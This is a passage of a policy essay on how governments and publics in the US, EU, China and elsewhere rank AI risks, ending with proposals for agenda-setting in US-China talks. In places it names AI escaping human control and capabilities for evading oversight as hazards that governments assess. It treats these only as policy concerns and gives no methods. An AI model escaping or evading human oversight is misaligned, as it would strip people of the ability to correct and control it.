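In the United States, Congress chose which risks to assess. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. They commissioned the assessment from RAND. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examines AI and five other risks.

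| Danger | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km across | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of the sky |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear that eruptions occur, limited on their global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
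| Warming of more than 4°C | Estimated at under 1% | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |
| Severe pandemic | Natural pandemics will increase | Strong for natural pandemics, weak for laboratory accidents and engineered pathogens |
| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modeling |

The risks in this table can't be sorted by likelihood. An eruption that happens once in 15,000 years has about a 0.7% chance of happening in a given century. Estimates for nuclear war range from below that to more than 100 times as high, and the table gives no figure for AI.

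Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not making probabilities central. First, they say there is too little evidence about several of the dangers, above all AI, and they expect that asking experts for numbers would not fix this. Second, the dangers arise from such different processes that ranking them by probability would "submerge more information than it would reveal". They instead asked how each danger would unfold, what effects it would have, what could reduce it and how good the evidence is.

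The MIT researchers, by contrast, asked experts for probabilities. Both teams accept that such numbers are uncertain but disagree about whether they help. A minister who divides a budget between AI and pandemics is guessing the relative size of the two risks, and a published estimate would let others challenge that guess. RAND's researchers could answer that the minister should choose measures that work under many assumptions, test them against bad scenarios and change them as evidence arrives. That is good advice for designing a policy, but it is less useful to a minister who must choose between policies because the budget covers only one.

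They describe AI partly as a danger in its own right, which could end with humans losing power over their future, and partly as something that makes nuclear war, pandemics and climate change worse, so a ranking could count the same harm twice. They also recommend weighing AI's harms against its benefits, which they don't do for asteroids because asteroids have no benefits. A government that subtracts the benefits will rank AI lower than one that counts only the harms, even if the two governments agree on how large the harms and benefits are.

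The researchers listed ways to respond to and recover from the other five dangers, such as stockpiling food, but put "not applicable" for AI because the possible pathways and outcomes are too uncertain. British planners avoid this difficulty by leaving AI out of their register.

The report is public and peer-reviewed, and it does not necessarily represent the department's official opinion. An earlier RAND project for the department was less open. RAND published its method but put the summary sheets on each hazard in a volume that the public can't obtain, so outsiders couldn't check the facts RAND used. The catastrophic risk assessment may become outdated because, according to PolicyRisk, the law requires a new report only every ten years, which is reasonable for volcanoes but very long for AI.

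### How the European Union sorts AI

European Union lawmakers sorted uses of AI into risk tiers when they wrote the AI Act, so the officials who apply it don't calculate the likelihood or severity of harm for each system. The lawmakers banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and put heavy duties on high-risk systems. Some other systems, including chatbots, have transparency duties, and most of the rest have few duties or none.

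A system can enter the high-risk tier because it is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, or because its use is on a list that covers areas such as hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. A company can remove a listed system from the tier if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does a narrow clerical task. The Commission can amend the list within limits, so lawmakers, officials and companies all have some say in which systems count as high-risk.

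The Act's tiers reflect more than how much harm a system could do. Social scoring is in the top tier and AI that could help someone make a pathogen is not, because European lawmakers see little in social scoring worth keeping, whereas a model that is good at biology is also useful to doctors. The Act also leaves out systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. Autonomous weapons are therefore missing because of how the Union and its member states divide their powers.

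The most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, fall under separate rules. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include these rules. In late 2023, when negotiators were close to a deal, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models. France and Germany both had promising AI companies. The final law has binding duties for models with "systemic risk" and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold measures the computation used to train a model, not the harm the model could do. Regulators like it because they can check it before anything goes wrong.

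The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, researchers and campaigners, names the dangers that signatories must always assess. There are four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation of people

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, listed six risks, including large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final version of July 2025 dropped those two as separate compulsory items, although companies must still look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code does not rank the remaining four. Each company sets its own thresholds for acceptable risk and gives its detailed assessments to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only summaries. Two signatories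 could therefore assess the same four risks and disagree about which is worst, and outsiders might not find out why.

### China's categories and grades

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, is guidance, not law. Cybersecurity specialists, research institutes and companies prepared it under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. It sorts risks by whether they arise in the technology itself (such as a model that nobody can explain), in its use, or in the wider effects of that use on society (such as lost jobs). It also covers the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

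The framework lists these groups in the order of a chain of causes, not by importance. It proposes to grade risks separately, by how capable a system is, the setting in which people use it and how widely they use it. A very capable system that runs a power grid would get a higher grade than a simple one that recommends films. As with the European threshold, an official can judge these features without estimating the probability of a disaster. The drawback is that, unlike the British score, the grade applies to a system in a particular setting and not to an event.

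TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, gives more detailed guidance. Its 2024 requirements for generative AI services list 31 risks in training data and model outputs. Companies have to test their models with at least 2,000 questions. They need at least 50 questions for each risk involving discrimination or violations of "core socialist values", a category that includes subversion, violence and obscenity. They need at least 20 for each of the other risks, such as copyright or privacy infringement.

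This is about as close as any of these governments comes to publishing a numerical weight, but the weight applies to testing effort. The committee was writing rules for services that talk to the public, under a regulator whose main job is to control online content. A security ministry in Beijing could be far more worried about AI-aided pathogens than the number of test questions suggests. The published texts also don't explain how officials settled their disagreements, so foreign readers can't see the argument that produced the categories.

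### Priorities inferred from action

What governments publish about AI risks is hard to compare, but their actions may also show which risks they prioritize. The clearest recent example is Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is almost entirely about cybersecurity. It directs agencies to strengthen the defense of government networks, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and prosecute people who use AI to break into computers.

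The order also created a class called "covered frontier models" and gave agencies 60 days to decide how to identify them. Officials test a model's advanced cyber capabilities in a classified process, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether it crosses the threshold. Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. Because the threshold covers only cyber capabilities, a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

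The order's focus on cyberattacks seems to reflect a danger that companies had just demonstrated, and not necessarily a judgment in Washington that cyberattacks are the worst AI hazard. In April, the AI company Anthropic had previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds complicated software flaws and can develop ways to exploit them, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports. Mondaq describes the order as a response to concern about that model and one from OpenAI. If the April announcement had been about a model that designs biological viruses, the order might well have been about biology.

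The drafting of the executive order shows the pressure from other interests. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* refers to months of reported debate inside the administration, with concern about national security on one side. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. Both the May draft and the signed order rule that out by forbidding any reading of the text that would authorize compulsory licensing. Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the signed text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22. One of the few changes concerned the period of government access. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and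 Security Executive Order* (2026) gives it as up to 90 days in the draft, and adds that some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order set it at 30, a cut that could have been made between May and June without anyone lowering their estimate of the cyber risk.

The government already employs people who can test hacking skills, owns networks that need protection, and can use existing criminal law, which probably also made the subject easier to choose. Officials can do much less about loss of control by a 30-day deadline. A hazard can therefore get a lot of attention because it is urgent, it is tractable, or the right agency already exists, and outsiders cannot tell these reasons apart.

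The risks that public institutes test for are also a poor guide to how governments rank them. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Five months later, the Chronic Risks Analysis listed biased decisions among the first harms from AI. The government had given the institute a narrow job and asked other officials to look at a much wider range of risks, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that it had changed its mind.

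Reporting rules can be even more misleading as a guide to how governments rank risks. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose high-risk system may have caused a serious incident normally has up to 15 days to report it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died and two if the incident has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The limit for infrastructure is probably shorter because other operators may have to protect themselves within hours of an attack on a power grid, not because European lawmakers consider a power cut worse than a death.

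A government's actions are better evidence of its priorities when they involve a sacrifice. If it moves money from one hazard to another, or accepts a dispute with its own companies over a rule, it shows that it thinks addressing the hazard is worth the sacrifice. The American order requires little of developers because its framework is voluntary, so it reveals little about how much growth the administration would give up for safety. Even a measure that involves a large sacrifice shows only that officials expected it to do enough good to be worthwhile, since they may fear another hazard more but not know how to address it.

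### Converting one government's answer into another's

Suppose British and American officials want to compare the danger of AI-aided attacks on drinking water. Britain has a score for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, while the United States has a threshold for AI models' hacking skills. Since only the British score is for an event, the officials would first have to agree on one event to assess, such as a million people losing water for a week. They would then estimate its likelihood over the same period and with the same assumptions about existing defenses, once for the world as it is and once for a world without AI.

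In a hypothetical example, the British put the chance at 6% over two years, or 4% without AI. If the threat is constant, that is about 14% over five years, or 10% without AI. The Americans put the five-year chance at 8%, or 2% without AI. The British see the larger danger over five years, but the Americans think AI adds more to it, about 6 percentage points compared with less than 5. A table with only the British score and the American threshold would not show either result.

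The European and Chinese categories allow no such calculation, because a probability cannot be recovered from a tier or a list of compulsory risks. Officials can still use them to check whether a hazard appears at all, provided they also ask whether the authors had the legal power to include a missing hazard. To learn which hazard another government considers worst, they would have to ask it to rank a common list and say whether the ranking comes from its scientists, its security services or the ministry that promotes its AI industry.

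## How perceptions of AI risk differ between countries

Pollsters and researchers can ask people directly about what governments leave out of their documents. Their surveys show that how much people worry about AI varies widely between countries. They show less about which AI hazard people in each country fear most, because most polls treat AI as a single subject and most studies of experts use their own list of hazards.

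### What publics fear

In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% across these countries were mainly concerned and 16% mainly excited. The share who were mainly concerned ranged from about half in the United States and Italy to 19% in India and 16% in South Korea, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

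Some of these differences may be a matter of timing. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows that 38% of Americans were mainly concerned in 2022, not far above the median for the 25 countries three years later. The share jumped to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT was spreading, and has barely changed since. It was also 52% in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults. A similar rise may come later in other countries, or it may not come at all.

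Pew's question also doesn't distinguish between different concerns, so an Italian who fears for her job and an American who fears a pandemic would give the same answer. Many respondents also knew little about AI. Pew found that in the median country 47% had heard only a little about it and 14% had heard nothing.

Some polls let people compare AI with other worries. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes one by the British firm Public First, which surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry. The poll treats AI as a single item, so it doesn't rank the risks of AI against each other.

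The Munich Security Index is more useful for separating hazards. *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Kekst CNC and the Munich Security Conference, covers 32 risks in the G7 countries and in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Among other questions, people rate from 0 to 10 how much damage each risk would do in their own country. Kekst CNC reports that people in the G7 worry most about cyberattacks, economic or financial crises and disinformation, while those in the other four countries worry most about climate change. Cyberattacks ranked first in the G7 but eighth in the other four countries, down from fourth a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Munich Security Conference*. AI can make both cyberattacks and disinformation worse, so a German minister who wanted to discuss them would probably find more support at home than an Indian one.

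### What experts and officials fear

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, surveyed 111 national security professionals. They were current and former officials, military officers, and academic or technical experts, according to IST's *AI and the Future of National Security*. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that 33% expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain control. About 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050, which the survey defined as at least 10 million deaths.

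European and American experts at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026 talked more about people misusing AI. Jiang (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai who attended, noticed that they increasingly shared a concern about non-state actors, who might use advanced AI for cyberattacks, for example.

Chinese experts named several of the same dangers when President Trump visited China in May 2026. The newsletter aisafetychina summarizes their articles in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The articles don't represent official policy but help shape the debate in China. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University wrote about non-state actors gaining cyber and biological capabilities, and about a malfunction that another country mistakes for a deliberate attack. Her colleague Sun Chenghao listed loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and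 deepfakes, and also wanted talks on employment. Cai Cuihong of Fudan named cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, threats to infrastructure and the use of AI in nuclear command. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could set off nuclear, biological, financial and other crises.

Loss of control appears in three of the four articles, although many people regard it as an American preoccupation. But these experts were mostly suggesting what China could usefully discuss with the United States, so they might have left out a hazard they considered terrible if they saw no hope of negotiating about it.

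*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks* (Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) found a different top risk, the use of AI in warfare. The study, part of a project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, surveyed and interviewed experts, with Latin America as its main case and the African Union as a comparison. After warfare, the experts ranked damage to society as a whole as the most severe risk, such as economic disruption and threats to reliable information. They seldom discussed catastrophe by itself and usually linked it to slow, weak governments and a lack of democratic control.

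The contrast with Munich may reflect differences in military power. Experts from military powers have reason to worry about terrorists acquiring AI, while people elsewhere may worry as much about those powers as about terrorists. This is conjecture, because the two groups answered different questions. MIT's survey of 272 experts can't test it either, because only five of those whose region is known came from Africa or Latin America.

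India seems to have a different main concern, which is access to the most advanced models. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) republished, describes India and many other developing countries as concerned with who gets this access and on what conditions.

### Four explanations for a difference

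Two countries may rank hazards differently because they are unequally exposed to them, believe different things about the facts, or weigh kinds of harm differently. The difference may also be an artefact of the survey, caused by translation or by people's habits in answering. These explanations call for different responses and show up differently in the data.

If exposure explains the differences between countries, people should worry more where AI has done more harm. Researchers could compare worry about AI fraud with losses per person, or worry about jobs with the share of work that employers have already automated. They could also check whether the most exposed people within each country are the most worried. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, offers an explanation of this kind. In a passage quoted in Founding Fuel's *Why AI Needs a New Safety Architecture* (2026),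 it says that perceptions of risk vary with how far a country has developed AI and how widely people use it.

The gap between Americans and South Koreans is a problem for that explanation. South Korea is a technologically advanced country with its own AI industry, yet the share of people who are mainly concerned is about three times as high in the United States. The general level of AI development can't account for this gap, but exposure could still matter if AI does different things in the two countries, such as threatening different jobs.

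Beliefs about facts are easier to test. Researchers can ask people in both countries for the probability of the same event by the same date, show everyone the same evidence and ask again. If the answers move closer together, at least part of the disagreement was about facts. To test for weights, researchers have to fix the facts and let people choose. They might tell officials to assume that one program would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 3% to 2%, and that another, at the same cost, would bring good AI tutors to five million children. If Indian and American officials accepted those numbers but chose differently, that would point to different weights, as with the two invented governments that agreed on every fact and still ranked their hazards in opposite orders.

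Both tests would help to interpret a passage on governments' priorities by Sundeep Waslekar, the Strategic Foresight Group's president. In the passage, which Founding Fuel quotes from his book, he says that systemic and existential risks seemed distant and abstract compared with the immediate challenges of growth and social inclusion. "Distant" suggests a belief about the facts. An official who thinks loss of control is 50 years away disagrees with the third of IST's respondents who expect it within ten. The comparison with growth and inclusion suggests giving AI risks less weight, and an official who does so might not change priorities even after accepting the American estimate. More evidence about AI could persuade the first official but might not change the second official's priorities.

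Survey results can differ between countries even when people's views don't. People in some countries avoid strong answers, and a translated word can be more alarming than the original. Cautious respondents can choose Pew's middle option, "equally concerned and excited", so a low share of concerned people doesn't prove that a country's population is unworried. Researchers can check for this by comparing the number of concerned people with the number of excited people, leaving out those in the middle. On that measure, the United States had five concerned people for every excited one in 2025, compared with about two in 2021. Researchers can also have a second translator translate the questions back into the original language, or ask everyone to rate the same short scenario about an AI failure, which shows how people in each country use the scale.

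A general habit of giving high or low scores can't explain the gap over cyberattacks in the Munich index. If Indians gave every risk two points more than Germans did, the Indian order would stay the same, so cyberattacks would not move from first place to eighth. A bad translation of the word could explain the gap, but not why cyberattacks fell four places in a year in Brazil, China, India and South Africa, unless the wording changed as well. Long-standing values are also an unlikely explanation for the fall, because they don't usually change that fast. It is more likely that people changed their minds about cyberattacks or that other dangers overtook them. The fall may also reflect only a small change in scores, because several of the 32 risks on the list can have almost the same score.

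### Do governments share four concerns?

Despite these differences, Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) argues that governments are coming to agree on the worst dangers of AI. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence Between the United States, China* (2026) names eight jurisdictions: Brazil, China, the European Union, India, South Africa, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Their shared concerns are offensive cyber capabilities, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of human control over AI.

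Waslekar's team identified the four dangers by looking for those that recur in policy frameworks and scientific warnings, according to ICT4Peace's summary. Although jurisdictions use different terms, such as "existential", "frontier" and "catastrophic" risks, the team judged that the underlying concerns were much the same. This is a reasonable way to find common ground, but it depends on the team's reading of the texts and mixes policies that governments have adopted with warnings they have received from scientists.

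The article that GCSP republished, which presents the report's case, gives an idea of how mixed the evidence is.

| Jurisdiction | Evidence in the article | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| China | A framework for testing extreme risks; technical standards | Shanghai AI Lab with Concordia AI, a safety organization; the standards committee TC260 |
| United Arab Emirates | A framework for advanced models | G42, a technology company |
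| South Korea | AI Framework Act | Lawmakers |
| Brazil | A law | Lawmakers |
| European Union | AI Act and guidance | Lawmakers and officials |
| India | Guidance | The government |
| United States | Voluntary testing before release; a draft federal bill; laws in California and New York | The president; two members of Congress; state lawmakers |
| South Africa | None | – |

A company's policy in Abu Dhabi is weak evidence of what the Emirati government fears. A discussion draft by two members of Congress has no legal force, and the American testing order covers only cyber capabilities. The article also credits Brazil with a law, but the report's executive summary describes Brazil as still developing its legislation. Still, the documents show that people in most of these places have thought about extreme risks, and some of the documents are binding.

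They don't show that the governments rank the four dangers alike. Two governments could list the same four and rank them in opposite orders. They also don't show that these four are the governments' top concerns, since a government could mention all four and still care more about unemployment. If each government had chosen four hazards from MIT's list of 24 and rejected the other 20, a perfect match would mean something, because two random picks would have a 1 in 10,626 chance of matching. But the same governments also regulate biased hiring, privacy and fraud, problems that Waslekar's team left out because it was looking for extreme risks.

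The four do not include the use of AI in warfare, which the experts in Ebner and colleagues' study ranked first. The Strategic Foresight Group covers it only through the danger that AI might speed up decisions about nuclear weapons, which the group places under cyber capabilities. This omission makes agreement look easier than it is, because the major powers are developing military AI themselves.

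The list also closely resembles the four compulsory risks in the EU's Code of Practice, which was a year old when the report appeared. Officials and researchers in several countries may have reached the same conclusion independently, which would make their agreement impressive. Or they may have read the same European drafts and scientific reports, in which case a single judgment has been counted several times. Comparing the dates, wording and citations of each country's texts would help show which happened.

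The report expects governments to agree on only part of its list of risks. According to ICT4Peace, the report's proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks would set minimum safeguards against two "ultimate dangers": AI that enables weapons of mass destruction and AI that permanently escapes human control. The compact would not cover manipulation or cyberattacks that fall short of mass destruction. It would cover loss of control, although the article that GCSP republished lists this among four risks that "nobody disputes" and then calls it the most debated of them.

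The Strategic Foresight Group has a stake in the finding too. Its *Existential Risks* (2026) says that since January 2025 the group has worked with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, to develop convergence among countries with substantial AI capabilities. The group is therefore reporting on the success of its own effort, though this doesn't make the finding wrong.

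Supporters can reply that governments don't need to rank the risks in the same order. Greminger (2026), who directs GCSP, said at the launch that shared perceptions of a threat may be enough for cooperation, even between strategic rivals. He is right about measures that help against several dangers at once. If one government fears pathogens most and another fears cyberattacks most, they can still both want developers to test models for the two dangers before release. The order matters when measures compete for the same money or the same few specialists, or when protection against one danger makes another worse.

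### Who gets to define the risk

A shared list may also show whose definition of the problem has prevailed, as an associate professor at Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy argues in Inquirer's *AI’s greatest risk*. The professor says scientists and officials keep meeting and agreeing that AI threatens everyone, then go home and compete, because defining the risk has become part of the competition. Leaders take that competition seriously, since geoeconomic confrontation came first in the survey behind the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026).

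The professor argues that people can measure the blast of a nuclear weapon and scientists have good indicators of climate change, but nobody can prove to everyone's satisfaction whether the greatest danger from AI is unemployment, discrimination or a machine takeover. Governments can therefore favor the definition that suits them. In the professor's account, each government builds its story about risk before working out the technical threats. The United States talks about existential risks from frontier models, which makes Silicon Valley both the source of the danger and an essential partner in controlling it. Europe talks about ethics and trustworthy AI, where its experience in regulation counts. China calls AI safety a global public good, which challenges Western dominance.

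According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong wants China and the United States to exchange methods for testing models and reporting incidents, but says China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone defines. Earlier research on ranking gives her concern some support, because the people who choose the categories and the scale influence the result.

But a critic could call Washington's definition self-serving whether it stressed frontier risks or played them down. Stressing them could be seen as promoting American companies as partners, and playing them down as protecting those companies from regulation. A fairer test is whether a government's emphasis changes with its interests or with the evidence. The result for the American order of June 2026 is mixed, because new evidence of models' hacking skills and pressure from industry both seem to have shaped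 it.

Evidence sometimes persuades people on both sides of the rivalry between the United States and China. The essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations cited the International AI Safety Report and pointed to Mythos, an American company's model, as an example of fast-growing capabilities. Chinese analysts with reason to resist American definitions could have dismissed both.

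The Tsinghua professor recommends that countries give up on a single framework and try different models of governance to see which work, but does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary or that cooperation is pointless. This approach could work well for biased hiring software, where one country's mistake mostly hurts its own people and others can learn from it. It is a poor plan for engineered pathogens, because a failure of governance in one country could kill people in all the others.

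### Lack of access as a danger

For many developing countries, not having AI is one of the leading dangers. A country without it may miss out on better medicine and teaching, its exporters may fall behind foreign rivals, and it may depend on a few foreign companies that can raise prices or cut off service. Ebner and colleagues describe Latin America as short of computing power and technical expertise and dependent on foreign technology firms. Their respondents rated companies lowest of all the groups involved in governing AI, largely because of the companies' profit motive and lack of transparency.

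An example with invented numbers shows how a country could rank lack of access to AI as its top AI risk. Suppose an AI diagnosis service would prevent 3,000 deaths a year in a country that can't get it, and an AI-aided pathogen has a 0.5% chance each year of killing 200,000 people there, or 1,000 deaths a year on average. The health minister would have good reason to rank lack of access first.

One objection is that the 3,000 deaths are a missed benefit, not a harm that AI causes, because the country is no worse off than if nobody had AI. If the minister counts missed benefits for this hazard, the minister should also count AI's benefits when ranking the others. But an exporter who goes bankrupt because foreign rivals have AI is worse off than if AI did not exist, and so is a hospital that came to rely on a foreign service and then lost it. Those losses belong in a risk ranking whichever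 baseline the minister uses. The entries closest to exclusion in MIT's taxonomy are power centralization and inequality, and a panel with so few experts from poorer countries was unlikely to say whether exclusion deserved its own entry.

Another reply is that countries without advanced AI are still exposed to its risks. ICT4Peace stresses in its summary that the four extreme risks are hard to contain within borders. A government that ranks exclusion first therefore still has reason to care about pathogens, and it may even be less able to cope with one.

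Preventing misuse of AI can conflict with widening access to it. Rules that keep powerful models from terrorists may also keep them from universities in Nairobi or Lima. Cai warns against using security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange, and says that a few technological powers should not govern AI to the exclusion of other countries. Releasing every model freely would give access to poorer countries, but also to criminals.

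The Strategic Foresight Group argues that importing countries have more power than they think. They can set safety conditions for the AI systems that their governments, banks and hospitals buy, and companies that want the business will have to meet them. Speakers at the launch suggested using minerals as well as markets to bargain for fair deals. The argument is plausible for India or Brazil, whose markets are too large for companies to ignore. But if a small country sets strict conditions alone, companies may not sell there, leaving it with less access than before.

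## Turning rankings into an agenda for talks between governments

Two governments with a few days for talks can't cover 24 hazards, but rankings can help them choose which to discuss. In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, according to CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). That wording leaves open which risks they will discuss. To use rankings this way, two governments would first agree on terms, then rank the same hazards separately, exchange their results and reasons, compare them and pick a few topics.

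### Agreeing on terms

The American and Chinese governments no longer use the same name for AI. On September 29 President Trump ordered the US government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as CCTV News reports. China's foreign ministry had said three days earlier that it respected the American wording, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian news item, but that doesn't settle what the term covers. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far better than people at almost everything. A Chinese official asked to rank "super intelligence risks" might think only of machines escaping control, while an American might include phone fraud.

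The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run an unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue on AI and security since October 2019. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds of discussion and three reports on terminology. Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, calls a shared glossary from August 2024 one of the dialogue's key outcomes, as Xu (2025) reports in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*. Dong Ting, a fellow at Tsinghua, said the work on definitions helped the group map where perceptions of risk diverge and was about "understanding why we define things differently."

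The word "controllable" shows why this is useful. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and always under human control (Xiao, 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). An American safety researcher would probably take both phrases to mean that people can stop a system that misbehaves. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, warns that words like "security" and "controllability" can also mean protecting a country's technology and national security from foreign threats.

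The two meanings of "controllable" can lead to opposite verdicts on the same model. An American company can switch off a closed model that runs on its own servers, which makes the model controllable in the first sense, but a Chinese hospital that relied on it could lose it overnight. In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its model Claude Fable 5 after the US government restricted foreign access (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*). If the hospital runs an open Chinese model on its own computers, no foreign supplier can cut it off, but the developer can't recall the copies that others have downloaded.

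When a term has two meanings, a glossary can give each its own entry and test. One test might be whether the operator can stop the system within a minute, and the other whether the system keeps working if a foreign supplier withdraws. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments themselves establish a way to define urgent safety concerns.

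### Ranking apart and giving reasons

Each government should finish its ranking before it sees the other's, because officials who have read a rival's list may adjust their own to match it or to bargain against it. Governments also have to decide whom to consult. Xiao, the deputy director of CISS, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies, universities and safety organizations have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the power to act on it. Kimmel suggests that Washington call for public comments, as it did for a new US-China trade board, and ask which safety efforts would be less successful without the other government. That question is more useful for setting an agenda than asking which risk is greatest, because a government doesn't need a summit to deal with a hazard it can reduce alone.

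The reasons for a ranking matter as much as the order of the risks. Two governments might both rank cyberattacks second, one because it fears criminals and the other because it fears attacks by the first government. They could work together against criminals, but they could not tell from the shared rank whether they had the same attackers in mind.

Reasons can also give away secrets. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs*, a brief on unofficial US-China dialogues, describes two ways this could happen. "Proliferation" means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" means revealing how capable a country's or a developer's systems already are. The brief lists topics that are unlikely to cause either:

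- companies' experience with risk assessments, testing and outside audits
- lessons from national regulation
- red lines that developers should not cross
- possible routes to a catastrophic accident or misuse
- safety methods that do little to make a system more capable, such as detecting unusual behavior

The brief is more selective about testing. It favors discussing how to govern tests in general, but it proposes sharing technical details only about tests for capabilities that could help an AI system evade oversight. It does not propose sharing detailed tests of weapons skills, presumably because a good test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would also reveal part of how to make one.

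A ranking can expose a country's weaknesses even if nobody mentions how an AI system works. A rival can usually estimate how much damage a failure of the water supply would do. If a government ranks an attack on water above an attack on electricity, although a blackout would plainly do more damage, the rival can infer that the water system is easier to break into. Governments can avoid this by ranking hazards for the world as a whole, or for an imaginary country with specified defenses. Their experts can then explain their reasoning without discussing defenses at home. Sorting hazards into broad bands is safer still, though it loses detail, as a risk matrix does.

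### Comparing the two orders

Suppose the invented governments of Northland and Southland score five topics from 1 to 5 by how much each topic matters to them.

| Topic | Northland | Southland | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided pathogens | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Cyberattacks | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| False information | 2 | 5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| Fraud | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loss of control | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

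Fraud and loss of control have the same average score, but talks on them would go very differently. On loss of control, Northland would send its best people, but the other side's officials would see no point in meeting. Fraud matters moderately to both sides. The minimum, the lower of the two scores, reflects this difference. If the agenda has room for three topics, ranking by the average gives pathogens, cyberattacks and false information, while ranking by the minimum replaces false information with fraud.

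Ranking topics by the lower of the two governments' scores suits a joint agenda better than ranking them by the average. Either government can refuse to discuss a topic, and an average only hides that refusal. The drawback is that a topic neither side feels strongly about ranks above one that greatly worries only one side. If Southland's officials rarely give high scores, the governments should also compare each topic's position in the two lists.

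Topics that only one side scores high need separate treatment. In *超越二元论* (2025), a paper in Chinese, Qi Haotian of Peking University argues that when countries perceive different levels of risk, their willingness to cooperate and their safety measures become uneven, which makes governance harder and friction more likely. Dropping loss of control from the agenda would not ease Northland's worry or make Southland any better prepared.

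The next step depends on why Southland gave loss of control a 1. If its officials doubt the evidence, Track 2 experts can work out which test result or incident would change their minds. If they accept the evidence but care more about other things, such as false information, the two governments can agree to hold a session on each topic, without either conceding anything on policy. If they suspect that the topic is a pretext for holding back Southland's AI industry, they might accept a smaller step, such as an agreement to report accidents, that doesn't limit what its companies build. Meanwhile, Northland should do what it can at home, since much of the work of keeping its own systems under control doesn't need Southland's consent.

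### What Chinese and American documents have in common

Governments don't publish scores like these, so researchers have looked for common ground in what governments write. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. Most were government policies or company papers. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country says to its own people.

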